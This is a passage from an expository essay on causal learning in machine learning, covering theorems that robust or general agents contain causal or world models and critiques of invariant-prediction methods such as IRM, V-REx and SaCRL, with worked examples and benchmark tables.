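The general proof repeats this procedure for any number of variables. It starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works upstream, with interventions that hold everything off the current path fixed. Let Q be the unknown difference in expected utility between two decisions under the intervention of interest, and let Δ be the difference under the intervention that reverses the choice. At the switching point q\*, the two must cancel:

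q\*Q + (1 − q\*)Δ = 0, so Q = Δ(1 − 1/q\*)

The observer can calculate Δ from the utility function, and Q then gives the one probability still unknown. To find a variable's direct causes, the observer changes the other variables one at a time and notes which changes affect its probabilities. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that an observer can learn so much from how a single decision responds, including how variables that the agent never sees affect each other.

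An agent that knew only correlations would fail this test. In the records, the switch is down and the lamp off 35% of the time, and the switch is up and the lamp on 45% of the time. The same records would arise if the switch had no effect on the lamp, the lamp were off 40% of the time, and the lamp's state influenced the switch's position. An agent that believed this would expect holding the switch down not to affect the lamp, so it would bet on "on" and win 30% of the time instead of 70%.

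### How the error grows with regret

A real agent will not change its bet at exactly the right point. In the first mixture, the expected scores for "on" and "off" differ by 1 − 1.4q. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 can make the wrong bet whenever the difference is smaller than 0.1, so its switching point could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.79. The observer's estimate of p is then between 0.64 and 0.78.

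| Regret bound δ | Estimated chance that the lamp is off, switch down (true value 0.70) | Estimated chance that the lamp is off, switch up (true value 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 to 0.88 | 0 to 0.25 |

Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the possible error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The observer can also miss weak causes. If holding the switch down changed the lamp's chance of being off by only two percentage points, an agent with a regret bound of 0.05 could ignore the switch. But any cause the observer finds is real, because the method adds an arrow only when the errors could not explain the difference. In the lamp example, the observer can always be sure that the switch affects the lamp if the regret bound is below about 0.23.

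Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, whereas guessing the direction would be right half the time. This suggests that an observer can recover the structure even from fairly mediocre agents, at least when there are only two variables and the observer can intervene on both.

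The online essay *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* argues that the proof for imperfect agents relies on three assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. The agent must not choose at random, its regret must be small for each observation and not only on average, and its switching points must be slightly shifted versions of the perfect agent's. The last assumption seems avoidable in simple cases. The lamp agent can bet erratically when q is between 0.64 and 0.79, but its share of "on" bets over all values of q still stays within that range, and the estimate depends only on that share. Randomness is a more serious problem, because an agent can have low regret even if it sometimes makes a bad bet at every value of q.

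### Agents whose actions change their environment

The original theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment. This excludes most robots and most of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It also excludes the pneumonia case, where sending a patient home affects whether the patient survives. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the decisions for which causal knowledge seemed most valuable.

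Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result that allows for "mediation", their term for an agent's actions affecting utility through the environment. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the model of an environment it shares with other agents and to work out the other agents' best policies.

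According to their workshop paper on the same result, the observer must know in advance every variable, the full utility function, and the variables that the decision directly affects, along with the other causes of those variables and all their probabilities. In one of its examples, an agent controls a sprinkler and wants wet grass without wasting water. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. The assumptions give the observer the entire graph here, and the agent's behavior adds only the probabilities of rain and of each month. In the pneumonia case, the observer would already have to know how sending patients home affects their survival, which is what we most want the agent to have learned.

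That version also requires a perfect agent. It can handle decisions over time by treating two consecutive time steps as one causal graph, as long as the mechanisms don't change. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm in the rainy season, when the soil is so wet that irrigation makes no difference. An observer who studied the agent on two rainy days would conclude that irrigation does not affect soil moisture, which is false in the dry season.

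### Agents that pursue many goals

Agents can also be general by reaching many goals in one environment that never shifts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such agents must contain a world model if they can achieve long sequences of sub-goals. A world model here means the transition probabilities, P(s′∣s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. For these agents, the result refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that an internal model is unnecessary because the world is its own best model.

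The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door 100 times, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. The robot first turns left or right. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. It can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely outcome. A perfect robot turns right for every k below 30 and left from 30 upward, so the point where it switches reveals the 30%. The repeated pushes provide a scale for measuring the probability, as mixtures of interventions did in the lamp example.

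Suppose an agent succeeds at every goal with up to n sub-goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then the observer's estimate of a transition probability P is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.07. If n is 1,000, the bound is slightly lower even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, so longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, or five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and know almost nothing about rare events, which matters for robustness because a shift may make them common.

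Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if it aims only at the immediate result of its next action. Even a perfect policy for such an agent places no limits on the transition probabilities. They then tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

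A world model of this kind contains less information than a causal graph. Suppose the switch and the lamp are two parts of one state, and both settle within a single time step after the robot acts. To plan, the robot needs only the probability of each combination, such as 35% for "down and off". As we saw, those probabilities are equally consistent with the switch controlling the lamp and the lamp moving the switch. The robot can reach every goal without knowing which is true, as long as nobody else holds the switch. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The transition probabilities still include some causal knowledge, because they give the effects of the robot's own actions.

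*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions. The new proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two options always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the agent has to favor the likelier option whenever the gap in likelihood is large enough, so an observer can still estimate the probability, though less accurately. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at.

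The extension to agents that cannot see the full state is less convincing as an account of understanding. The goals refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. With no time limit, an agent can pursue these goals perfectly by wandering at random after its first move, so it only has to choose the right option at the start. Cifuentes points out both oddities. An agent whose goals referred only to what it could observe might pursue them perfectly while knowing little about the underlying world, and the theorem might also fail if delay were penalized.

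### What "contain" means

According to Richens and Everitt, a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so anyone who has one can calculate the other. This is weaker than claiming that the agent reasons with a causal model. A table listing the best bet for every mixture of interventions on the switch and the lamp would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could find the 0.7 by looking for the row where the bets change. But the table would only provide bets, and the observer would have to supply the list of variables, the utility function and all of the algebra.

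The table would be just as robust as an agent that reasoned, so the difference doesn't affect the claim about robustness. It does affect two other claims by Richens and Everitt. They suggest that an agent trained on many environments could use its causal model for tasks it wasn't trained on, but the theorem shows only that someone with access to the agent's policy could do so. They also hope to extract readable causal models from capable agents that control systems humans don't understand, such as fusion plasmas. In the workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, extraction time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Someone also has to name the right variables first.

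Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They compare their result with older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which infer an agent's beliefs from its choices and can do so even when those beliefs are false. The new theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds. If we assume instead that the agent would succeed if the world were as it believes, the same method recovers its beliefs, true or false. An engineer might find that version more useful, since it could show where an agent's model of the world is wrong.

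To show that a system uses its model, researchers have to examine the system's internals. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it represented the state of the board, which a table of moves would not do. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

### Does any real agent meet the premise?

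The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of interventions on every variable upstream of the utility. No finite series of tests could establish that for a real agent, and many of the interventions, such as changing a hospital patient's genes, are impossible to carry out. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts will have learned part of the causal model. That seems right, but the part they learn can be small.

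In the laboratory example, the predictor that averages the exposure and the laboratory reading has an error within 0.3 of the best possible whenever the reading's sensitivity is between half and twice its training value. That predictor is a fixed formula that contains no information about which variable causes which, and its user would not need any until a laboratory with a very different sensitivity appeared. The theorem is therefore compatible with the success of the models that used every feature in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks.

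Richens and Everitt limit their claim to agents that adapt without retraining, so it also leaves out agents that learn on the spot. Given enough trials, an agent that started from nothing in every new environment could end up with low regret in all of them. It would not need a causal model beforehand, because it could get the information from the new environment. Brooks had something close to this in mind, and collecting a few labelled cases after a shift is a similar strategy. Richens and colleagues accept that some learning of this kind is necessary in any domain too complicated to model in advance. Learning on the spot is a poor option, though, where early mistakes do serious harm.

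One could also object that the premise already assumes the conclusion. Richens and colleagues come close to saying so when they discuss tests like the one on the Othello network, warning that assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". I don't think this makes the theorem empty, since few people would have guessed that one decision could reveal the whole graph. But it does mean the theorem gives us no independent reason to expect such agents to exist.

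### What the theorem says about training

The theorem is more useful for ruling out methods of training a robust agent than for finding one. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however strongly its training rewards robustness. Suppose someone claims to have an algorithm that learns from one table of features and labels and then adapts to any shift in either. By the theorem, that table would have to determine whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, and without further assumptions it doesn't. In the disease and smoking examples, the right response to a higher base rate depended on this direction of causation. Unlabelled data from the new environments can help, because if the features change whenever someone intervenes on the label, the label must be a cause of the features.

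Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, had already shown how training data can mislead an agent. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a driving system that can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the system learns to brake when the light is on. When the system itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A system that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on the road and drives better. Here, unlike in most of Nastl and Hardt's comparisons, an extra feature does harm, and the system's own actions cause the shift.

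De Haan and colleagues solved this by training one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by trying the policy out or asking the expert about particular situations. A small amount of such intervention was enough to identify it, which they could not have done from the recordings alone.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* that an agent's interventions can come after training. They trained agents, without letting them act, to imitate an expert that experimented to find out which variables affected which and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents were later allowed to act, they experimented in the same way, and discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. Language models could do something similar after reading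 a few worked examples with explanations.

This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because Lampinen and colleagues' recordings contained experiments, and their agents could run more. De Haan and colleagues' recordings, by contrast, showed only an expert driving normally. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had learned how to find causal models, so they did not need the right one in advance. Agents like these can be robust in environments where they have time to experiment, although they don't meet Richens and Everitt's condition of adapting without practice.

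More recent work on reinforcement learning makes the required assumptions explicit. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent calculates its policy from the data it has collected and a set of assumptions about the structure of the environment. The data may come from its own experiments or from records of what others did. As in the drug example, an agent with only such records still has to assume something about how people chose the treatments.

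## Can invariant predictors be learned from several environments?

The minimax theorem for causal predictors helps only a designer who knows which features cause the target. Often nobody knows this, and the designer can't learn it from one pooled dataset. But if the data come from several environments, the designer can look for a relation that stays the same in all of them and treat that as evidence of causation. Since about 2015, researchers have developed a family of algorithms based on this idea.

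### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this idea into a search method called invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the features, the method tests whether the target's distribution given those features is the same in every environment. It returns only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

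The earlier laboratory example illustrates this. Severity is Y = X₁ + U, where X₁ is exposure, and the reading is X₂ = aY + V. Suppose the data come from two laboratories with sensitivities a = 1 and a = 2, and that the average exposure is 0 around the first and 1 around the second.

| Features | Best prediction, first laboratory | Best prediction, second laboratory | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | No |
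| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67X₂ | 0.44X₂ + 0.11 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.2X₁ + 0.4X₂ | No |

Only X₁ passes, so the method correctly returns it. If people around both laboratories had the same exposure, the severity would have the same distribution in both places and the empty set would pass too. The empty set and {X₁} share no features, so the method would return nothing. To find a cause this way, the researcher needs environments that differ in that cause.

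The method is designed to limit false positives, though it may miss some direct causes. If the target's mechanism never changes and there are no hidden confounders, the true set of direct causes passes a 5% test at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, every feature the method returns is a direct cause, so the chance of returning any false cause is at most 5%.

Testing subsets of features for invariance also has practical limits. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features have about a million. Hidden confounders can make every subset fail, as happened with Kostin and colleagues' gene data. Someone also has to define the features first. A single pixel of an X-ray doesn't cause anything of interest, so testing subsets of pixels would be pointless.

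### Learning the features as well

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method for such data in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, together with a classifier w that uses those features. The pair is an invariant predictor if the same w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average value of the target, given the features, is the same in all of them. Among such pairs, IRM looks for the one with the lowest total error:

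min_{Φ, w} Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The problem has two levels, because every change to Φ requires a new search for the best classifier in each environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls it generally infeasible. The practical version drops the inner search. It lets Φ produce the prediction itself, fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1, and penalises Φ if a different multiplier would do better in some environment:

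min_Φ Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

With squared error, the penalty is zero when the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions in every environment. The weight λ determines how much training accuracy the designer will give up to reduce the penalty.

Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed REx, a method with a simpler penalty that compares the errors themselves. Its most common version, V-REx, minimises the average error plus a multiple of the variance of the error across environments. It penalises variance because a trend in the errors may continue in new environments, and a predictor with equal errors has no such trend. For example, a predictor that is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in another could be wrong 90% of the time in a third that differs in the same direction by much more.

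However, V-REx assumes that the target is equally hard to predict in every environment. If U had a variance of 1 at one laboratory and 2 at the other, the causal predictor would have errors of 1 and 2. V-REx would penalise this difference, but IRM would not.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test of these methods is Colored MNIST, which Jalaldoust and colleagues also used to try their worst-case search. The task is to decide whether a red or green digit is five or higher. Arjovsky and colleagues, who designed it, flip a quarter of the labels at random. The colour agrees with the resulting label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Predicting from shape is therefore 75% accurate in every environment, while predicting from colour is 85% accurate on average in training and 10% accurate in the test.

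A classifier that made the best use of both features in training would go by colour alone. Shape changes the odds by a factor of 3 and colour by a factor of about 5.7, so colour outweighs shape whenever they disagree. ERM should therefore do badly in the test environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports a test accuracy of about 17% for ERM, 67% for IRM and 73% for a classifier trained on grey images.

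IRM can reject colour only because its classifiers predict probabilities. The best yes-or-no prediction from colour is the same in both training environments, so colour would count as invariant if only accuracy were measured. But the right confidence in that prediction is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other.

### How the wrong predictor can pass

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) proves that, in a linear model with several spurious features, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. With too few environments, some combination of the spurious features appears invariant and has a lower training error than the predictor IRM is supposed to find.

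A similar thing can happen in the laboratory example if the laboratories have sensitivities of 1 and 2 and people around both have the same exposure. The predictor (X₂ − X₁)/2 makes no causal sense, since it treats exposure as a sign of a milder disease. But its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions at both laboratories, so its IRM penalty is zero, like that of X₁.

| Predictor | Error, a = 1 (training) | Error, a = 2 (training) | Error, a = 0 (new) | Error, a = −1 (new) |
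|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.52 | 3.12 |
| Causal, X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other zero-penalty predictor, (X₂ − X₁)/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

If more than half of the training cases come from the second laboratory, (X₂ − X₁)/2 has a lower average error than X₁, and IRM will select it no matter how many cases there are. In a new laboratory where the sensitivity is reversed, this predictor's error is about twice that of least squares. A third training laboratory with any other sensitivity would rule it out. V-REx could reject it with only the first two laboratories, because its errors in them are unequal.

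Kamath and colleagues described a further weakness of the practical penalty in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). The penalty checks only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would help. A predictor can pass this check even though a different adjustment, such as raising the predictions for green digits and lowering them for red ones, would help in one environment and hurt in another. Kamath and colleagues found that IRM could therefore do worse than ERM on very simple problems, even with unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a related problem with flexible models, which can almost satisfy the penalty on the training data and still behave like ERM on inputs very different from that data.

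IRM's original guarantee covers only linear models and sufficiently diverse environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to polynomial models, but the extended guarantee assumes a number of environments that grows as nᵖ for n input dimensions and polynomials of degree p. With ten inputs and quadratic relations, that is on the order of a hundred environments, which few real datasets have.

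### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, which gave early support to the case for ERM, used a test suite called DomainBed. Each method gets 20 random settings and three runs of each, and the researchers choose between the settings using only data from the training environments. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reprints the results for 14 methods and adds results for its own new method. The datasets include PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of object in four styles. Each test used an environment that was absent from training.

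| Method | Colored MNIST, reversed colours | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| V-REx | 10.2% | 84.9% | 66.4% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 86.2% | 68.7% |
| Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method | 76.0% | 84.6% | 69.3% |

On the object images, IRM did about two points worse than ERM and V-REx did about as well as ERM. CORAL, which makes the features have similar correlations in every environment and has no particular causal justification, did slightly better. Nastl and Hardt tested several methods that search for invariant predictors on tabular data and found no advantage for them either.

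Much of the gap between IRM's 10% on Colored MNIST and the original 67% probably comes from how researchers choose a method's settings, including λ. On new data from the training environments, a classifier that relies on colour is right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for one that ignores colour. Choosing settings by this accuracy therefore rejects the models in which the penalty worked. Choosing them by accuracy in the test environment avoids this problem, but a designer who had that data could also train on it.

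This doesn't explain the object images, but Ahuja and colleagues' theory may help. They prove that under covariate shift, ERM and IRM arrive at the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. IRM has an advantage only with confounders or anti-causal features, where ERM keeps relying on unstable features even with unlimited data. In tests on four versions of Colored MNIST, IRM did much better than ERM in the three where the label or a confounder influenced the colour, but not in the one with covariate shift. They also point out that many datasets may have no anti-causal features, because people often label an image after looking at it, so the image causes the label. If the object benchmarks are like this, we shouldn't expect IRM to beat ERM.

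### When there is no invariant predictor to find

As Reddy and colleagues argued, a shift in a hidden confounder can leave no invariant predictor for these methods to find. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of several panels of people who answer moral questions, such as whether a scientist should test an intelligence-enhancing drug on a volunteer who might suffer permanent mental harm. Suppose that 90% of people who judge actions by their outcomes would say yes, but only 20% of people who follow strict moral rules would. If the first group makes up 80% of a panel's respondents, 76% of the respondents say yes. If it makes up only 30%, 41% say yes. Each group says yes at the same rate on both panels, yet no prediction based on the question alone is right for both.

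In general, with u for the hidden variable,

P(y∣x) = Σ_u P(u∣x) P(y∣x, u)

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that the second factor, how each kind of person answers, is the same everywhere, while the first may change. The training data determine only the sum, so many pairs of factors fit. Their algorithm searches these pairs for the worst new environment, as in their earlier work on partial transportability. Instead of the selection diagram, they assume a single graph in which a hidden variable affects both the input and the label.

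The 76% accuracy on Colored MNIST is slightly higher than the 75% that shape alone should allow. Many of the classifiers had error rates of about 22% to 30% in the reversed environment and 35% to 42% in the training environments, whereas a classifier that ignored colour would do equally well in both. These classifiers seem to have learned to treat a colour as evidence against the label it usually accompanied in training, which would lower their accuracy in an environment where colour and label still agreed.

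The method did slightly worse than ERM on PACS. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that artistic style partly determines what a picture seems to show, so the second factor changes as well. The method's guarantee also requires both factors to be simple functions of a pretrained network's features. It further restricts which inputs can occur in the new environment, and nobody can check this condition without data from that environment.

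### Different graphs need different invariances

IRM may also require the wrong kind of stability. It requires P(Y∣features) to be the same in every environment, which is right for some causal graphs and wrong for others. Two of the medical examples above show this, and so does the following one. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are old, but the second hospital takes more severe cases and nobody records severity. The death rates for old and young patients are 20% and 10% at the first hospital, and 40% and 30% at the second.

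| | Symptom of a disease (base rate rises) | Smoking and lung disease (more people smoke) | Old age and death (severity rises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y∣feature) | 0.33 → 0.82 | **0.15 → 0.15** | 0.20 → 0.40 |
| P(feature∣Y) | **0.90 → 0.90** | 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| P(feature) | 0.27 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.40 | **0.50 → 0.50** |

Only P(Y∣smoking) is stable for smoking, and only P(symptom∣Y) is stable for the symptom. A method that requires a stable P(Y∣feature) would discard the symptom, although the symptom is informative and its mechanism hasn't changed. A method that requires a stable P(feature∣Y) would keep the symptom but discard smoking.

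Finding the stable quantity doesn't always solve the prediction problem. Predictions from the symptom still need the label shift correction when the base rate changes. For age, the stable quantity gives no information about the death rate, which has doubled among old patients. Detecting that change would require new information about severity or outcomes.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three kinds of graph that correspond to these columns:

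- **Anti-causal.** The target causes the features. The representation should be independent of the environment among cases with the same label.
- **Confounded-descendant.** The features cause the target, and a hidden variable that differs between environments influences the features. The target should be independent of the environment given the representation, as IRM requires.
- **Confounded-outcome.** The hidden variable influences the target directly. The representation should have the same distribution in every environment.

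### Choosing an invariance from the data

Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, is designed to identify which of the three invariances is appropriate while it learns the representation. For each invariance, it calculates a violation score that is zero if the required independence holds. Under their assumptions, a representation that predicts well can satisfy the right invariance but not the wrong ones. A representation that gives every input the same value would satisfy all three but predict badly, so the method minimises prediction error at the same time.

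The penalty is a weighted combination of the three scores. If V_k is the score for invariance k, its weight is

α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ_j exp(−βV_j)

The method starts with β = 1 and gradually raises it to 50. Scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 get almost equal weights at first (35%, 34% and 32%), but by the end their weights are 81%, 18% and 1%. The gradual increase helps because early scores are noisy. In one test, committing to the lowest score from the start reduced the share of runs that found the right graph from 89% to 80%.

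On artificial data with 5,000 examples, the method identified the graph at least 95% of the time. With 500 examples, it recognised anti-causal data only 68% of the time. Behnam and Wang also built five tests from published causal networks, and the method was right in 75% to 95% of runs on each. But they kept only tests in which the competing invariance clearly failed, which excluded harder cases.

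The evidence on prediction is weaker. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL got 45% accuracy in the reversed environment, compared with 27% for ERM and 21% for IRM, but guessing would get 50%. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy in the test environment. They attribute IRM's low score to enforcing the wrong invariance. But the environments differ only in colour, so a representation of shape alone satisfies all three invariances, including IRM's. The low score must have another cause, such as the practical penalty or the training procedure.

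SaCRL beat ERM by two to four points on PACS, OfficeHome and a third image benchmark when Behnam and Wang trained only a small model on top of a fixed, pretrained network. When they trained the whole network in one of the PACS tests, SaCRL got 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The statistical tests also rejected all three invariances on PACS for every held-out style, so at best SaCRL was choosing the closest of three wrong graphs. It chose the anti-causal graph for two of the held-out styles and the confounded-descendant graph for the other two.

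Instead of assuming one graph, SaCRL makes several weaker assumptions. The true graph must be one of the three, and the environments must act through hidden variables, not by directly changing the link between features and target. Colored MNIST seems to break the second condition, since its environments differ in how the label determines the colour. The environments must also differ in P(X), P(X∣Y) and P(Y∣X), or SaCRL can't test all the invariances. A designer can check for these differences before training, and Behnam and Wang recommend ERM if there are none. In one experiment, SaCRL found the right graph in about 72% of runs with two environments, 89% with three and 97% with four.

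### Invariant features that do nothing

An algorithm may find an invariant feature that isn't useful. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) points out that a feature can be stable just because every environment uses the same equipment or image processing. If every hospital's software adds the same black border to its scans, the border is invariant but useless for diagnosis.

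An invariant feature can also predict the target without affecting it. Prescriptions of donepezil might predict severe dementia equally well at every clinic with the same prescribing policy, but withholding the drug would not prevent dementia. Cheng and Li argue formally that, in general, a condition on what we observe in each environment, such as a stable P(features∣Y), does not constrain what would happen if someone intervened on a feature.

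They therefore propose testing features by intervention. Their method divides a representation into segments and tests each one in two ways. It replaces the segment with one from another image and checks whether a correct prediction becomes wrong. It also keeps the segment, replaces all the others, and checks whether the prediction stays correct. The method scores each segment by its worst results across the training environments, keeps the few best segments, and trains a new classifier on them.

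Cheng and Li trained digit classifiers on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast images and tested them on rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned ones. Their method averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 72% for IRM and 58% for ERM. On inverted images, where the light and dark areas swap, it got 85%, while IRM got 38% and ERM 10%. When they trained on two of the styles in PACS and tested on the other two, their method got 91% and ERM 84%.

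However, the interventions change the classifier's internal features and not the world, so they show what the classifier relies on, which may not be what causes the label. Colour would pass both tests in the training environments of Colored MNIST. Replacing it would change the answer of a classifier that relied on it, and keeping only colour would leave the answer right 80% to 90% of the time. None of the shifts in Cheng and Li's digit experiment reverses a correlation like this, so the results don't show that the method would avoid relying on colour.

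The test also requires each segment to represent the same thing in every environment. Cheng and Li note that a learned representation's coordinates aren't unique. A designer can mix them with any reversible function and have the classifier undo the mixing without changing any prediction. Replacing one mixed coordinate then changes a different combination of the original ones, so the test can give different results about which features matter for the same classifier.

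## Can causal variables be recovered from raw data?

Most of the methods so far start from variables that somebody has already defined, such as age, smoking or a laboratory reading. Images, sound and text don't come with such a list. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables as well as the relations between them. It usually assumes that a few latent (unobserved) variables z cause one another in some pattern and produce the observation x through a mixing function g:

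x = g(z)

The learner is given only x, not z, g or the causal graph. For a medical scan, z might include the severity of a disease and the brightness setting of the scanner. If the learner could recover these as separate numbers, a designer could keep severity and drop brightness, and a new scanner with a different brightness setting would not make predictions worse.

### Why passive data cannot settle it

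Suppose severity S and brightness B are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

U = (S + B)/√2 and V = (S − B)/√2

U and V are also independent with the same normal distribution, because the joint density depends only on S² + B², which equals U² + V². We can recover S and B from U and V, so a different mixing function produces exactly the same scans from U and V. We therefore can't tell from any number of scans which pair generated them. The choice matters after a shift, because if a new scanner raises B by 2, S doesn't change, but U rises by 1.4 and V falls by 1.4.

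*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. This holds even for distributions that, unlike the normal, don't look the same from every angle. With uniform variables, for example, we can stretch each one into a normal variable, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. Two systems with different latent variables can therefore produce identical data, and an algorithm given only x must get the variables wrong for at least one of them.

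Latent variables are harder to recover when some of them cause others. Suppose severity, S, causes swelling, which equals S + N, where N is independent noise. A learner could describe the scans as well with S and N as with severity and swelling, and would then conclude that the causal graph has no arrows. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) that this alternative always exists, because the noise terms of a structural causal model determine all its other variables.

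Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate the underlying factors. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that better separation reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. Their theorem covers arbitrary systems, so a learner may still succeed on a real system by exploiting some special structure in it, but the learner has to assume that structure because the data can't confirm it.

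### What breaks the tie

Data collected under different conditions can rule out many of the alternatives. Suppose a second batch of scans comes from a machine whose brightness varies twice as much, and a third from a hospital where severity varies twice as much. The learner doesn't know what changed, but assumes only one mechanism changed in each batch.

| Candidate variables | Second batch | Third batch |
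|---|---|---|
| S and B | Only B changes | Only S changes |
| U and V | Both change, with a correlation of −0.6 | Both change, with a correlation of 0.6 |
| B and S + B, with an arrow from B to S + B | Only B changes | Only the noise in S + B changes |

The learner can reject U and V, which would require two mechanisms to change in each batch. To reject the pair B and S + B as well, it has to assume that the interventions are perfect, meaning that each one cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. In the third batch, S + B still depends on B, so nobody can have made a perfect intervention on S + B.

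Other kinds of data can serve a similar purpose. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) classifies them by what stays the same.

| Data | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paired views | Two scans of one patient on different machines | The patient's exact severity |
| Interventions in separate environments | Scans of different patients before and after a change of machine | The distribution of every variable the change doesn't affect |
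| Time | A video in which each action alters one variable | How the other variables depend on the previous moment |
| Several tasks | Predicting both survival and length of stay from a scan | The variables that both tasks use |

Paired views, such as two scans of the same patient, are especially informative. If brightness varies freely between the scans, a quantity that is always the same in both can't depend on brightness. A learner trained to find the most informative such quantity will recover severity, or a reversible function of it. However, few datasets contain pairs in which everything else stayed the same.

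### A theorem with its assumptions

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, prove a result for unpaired data. They assume that:

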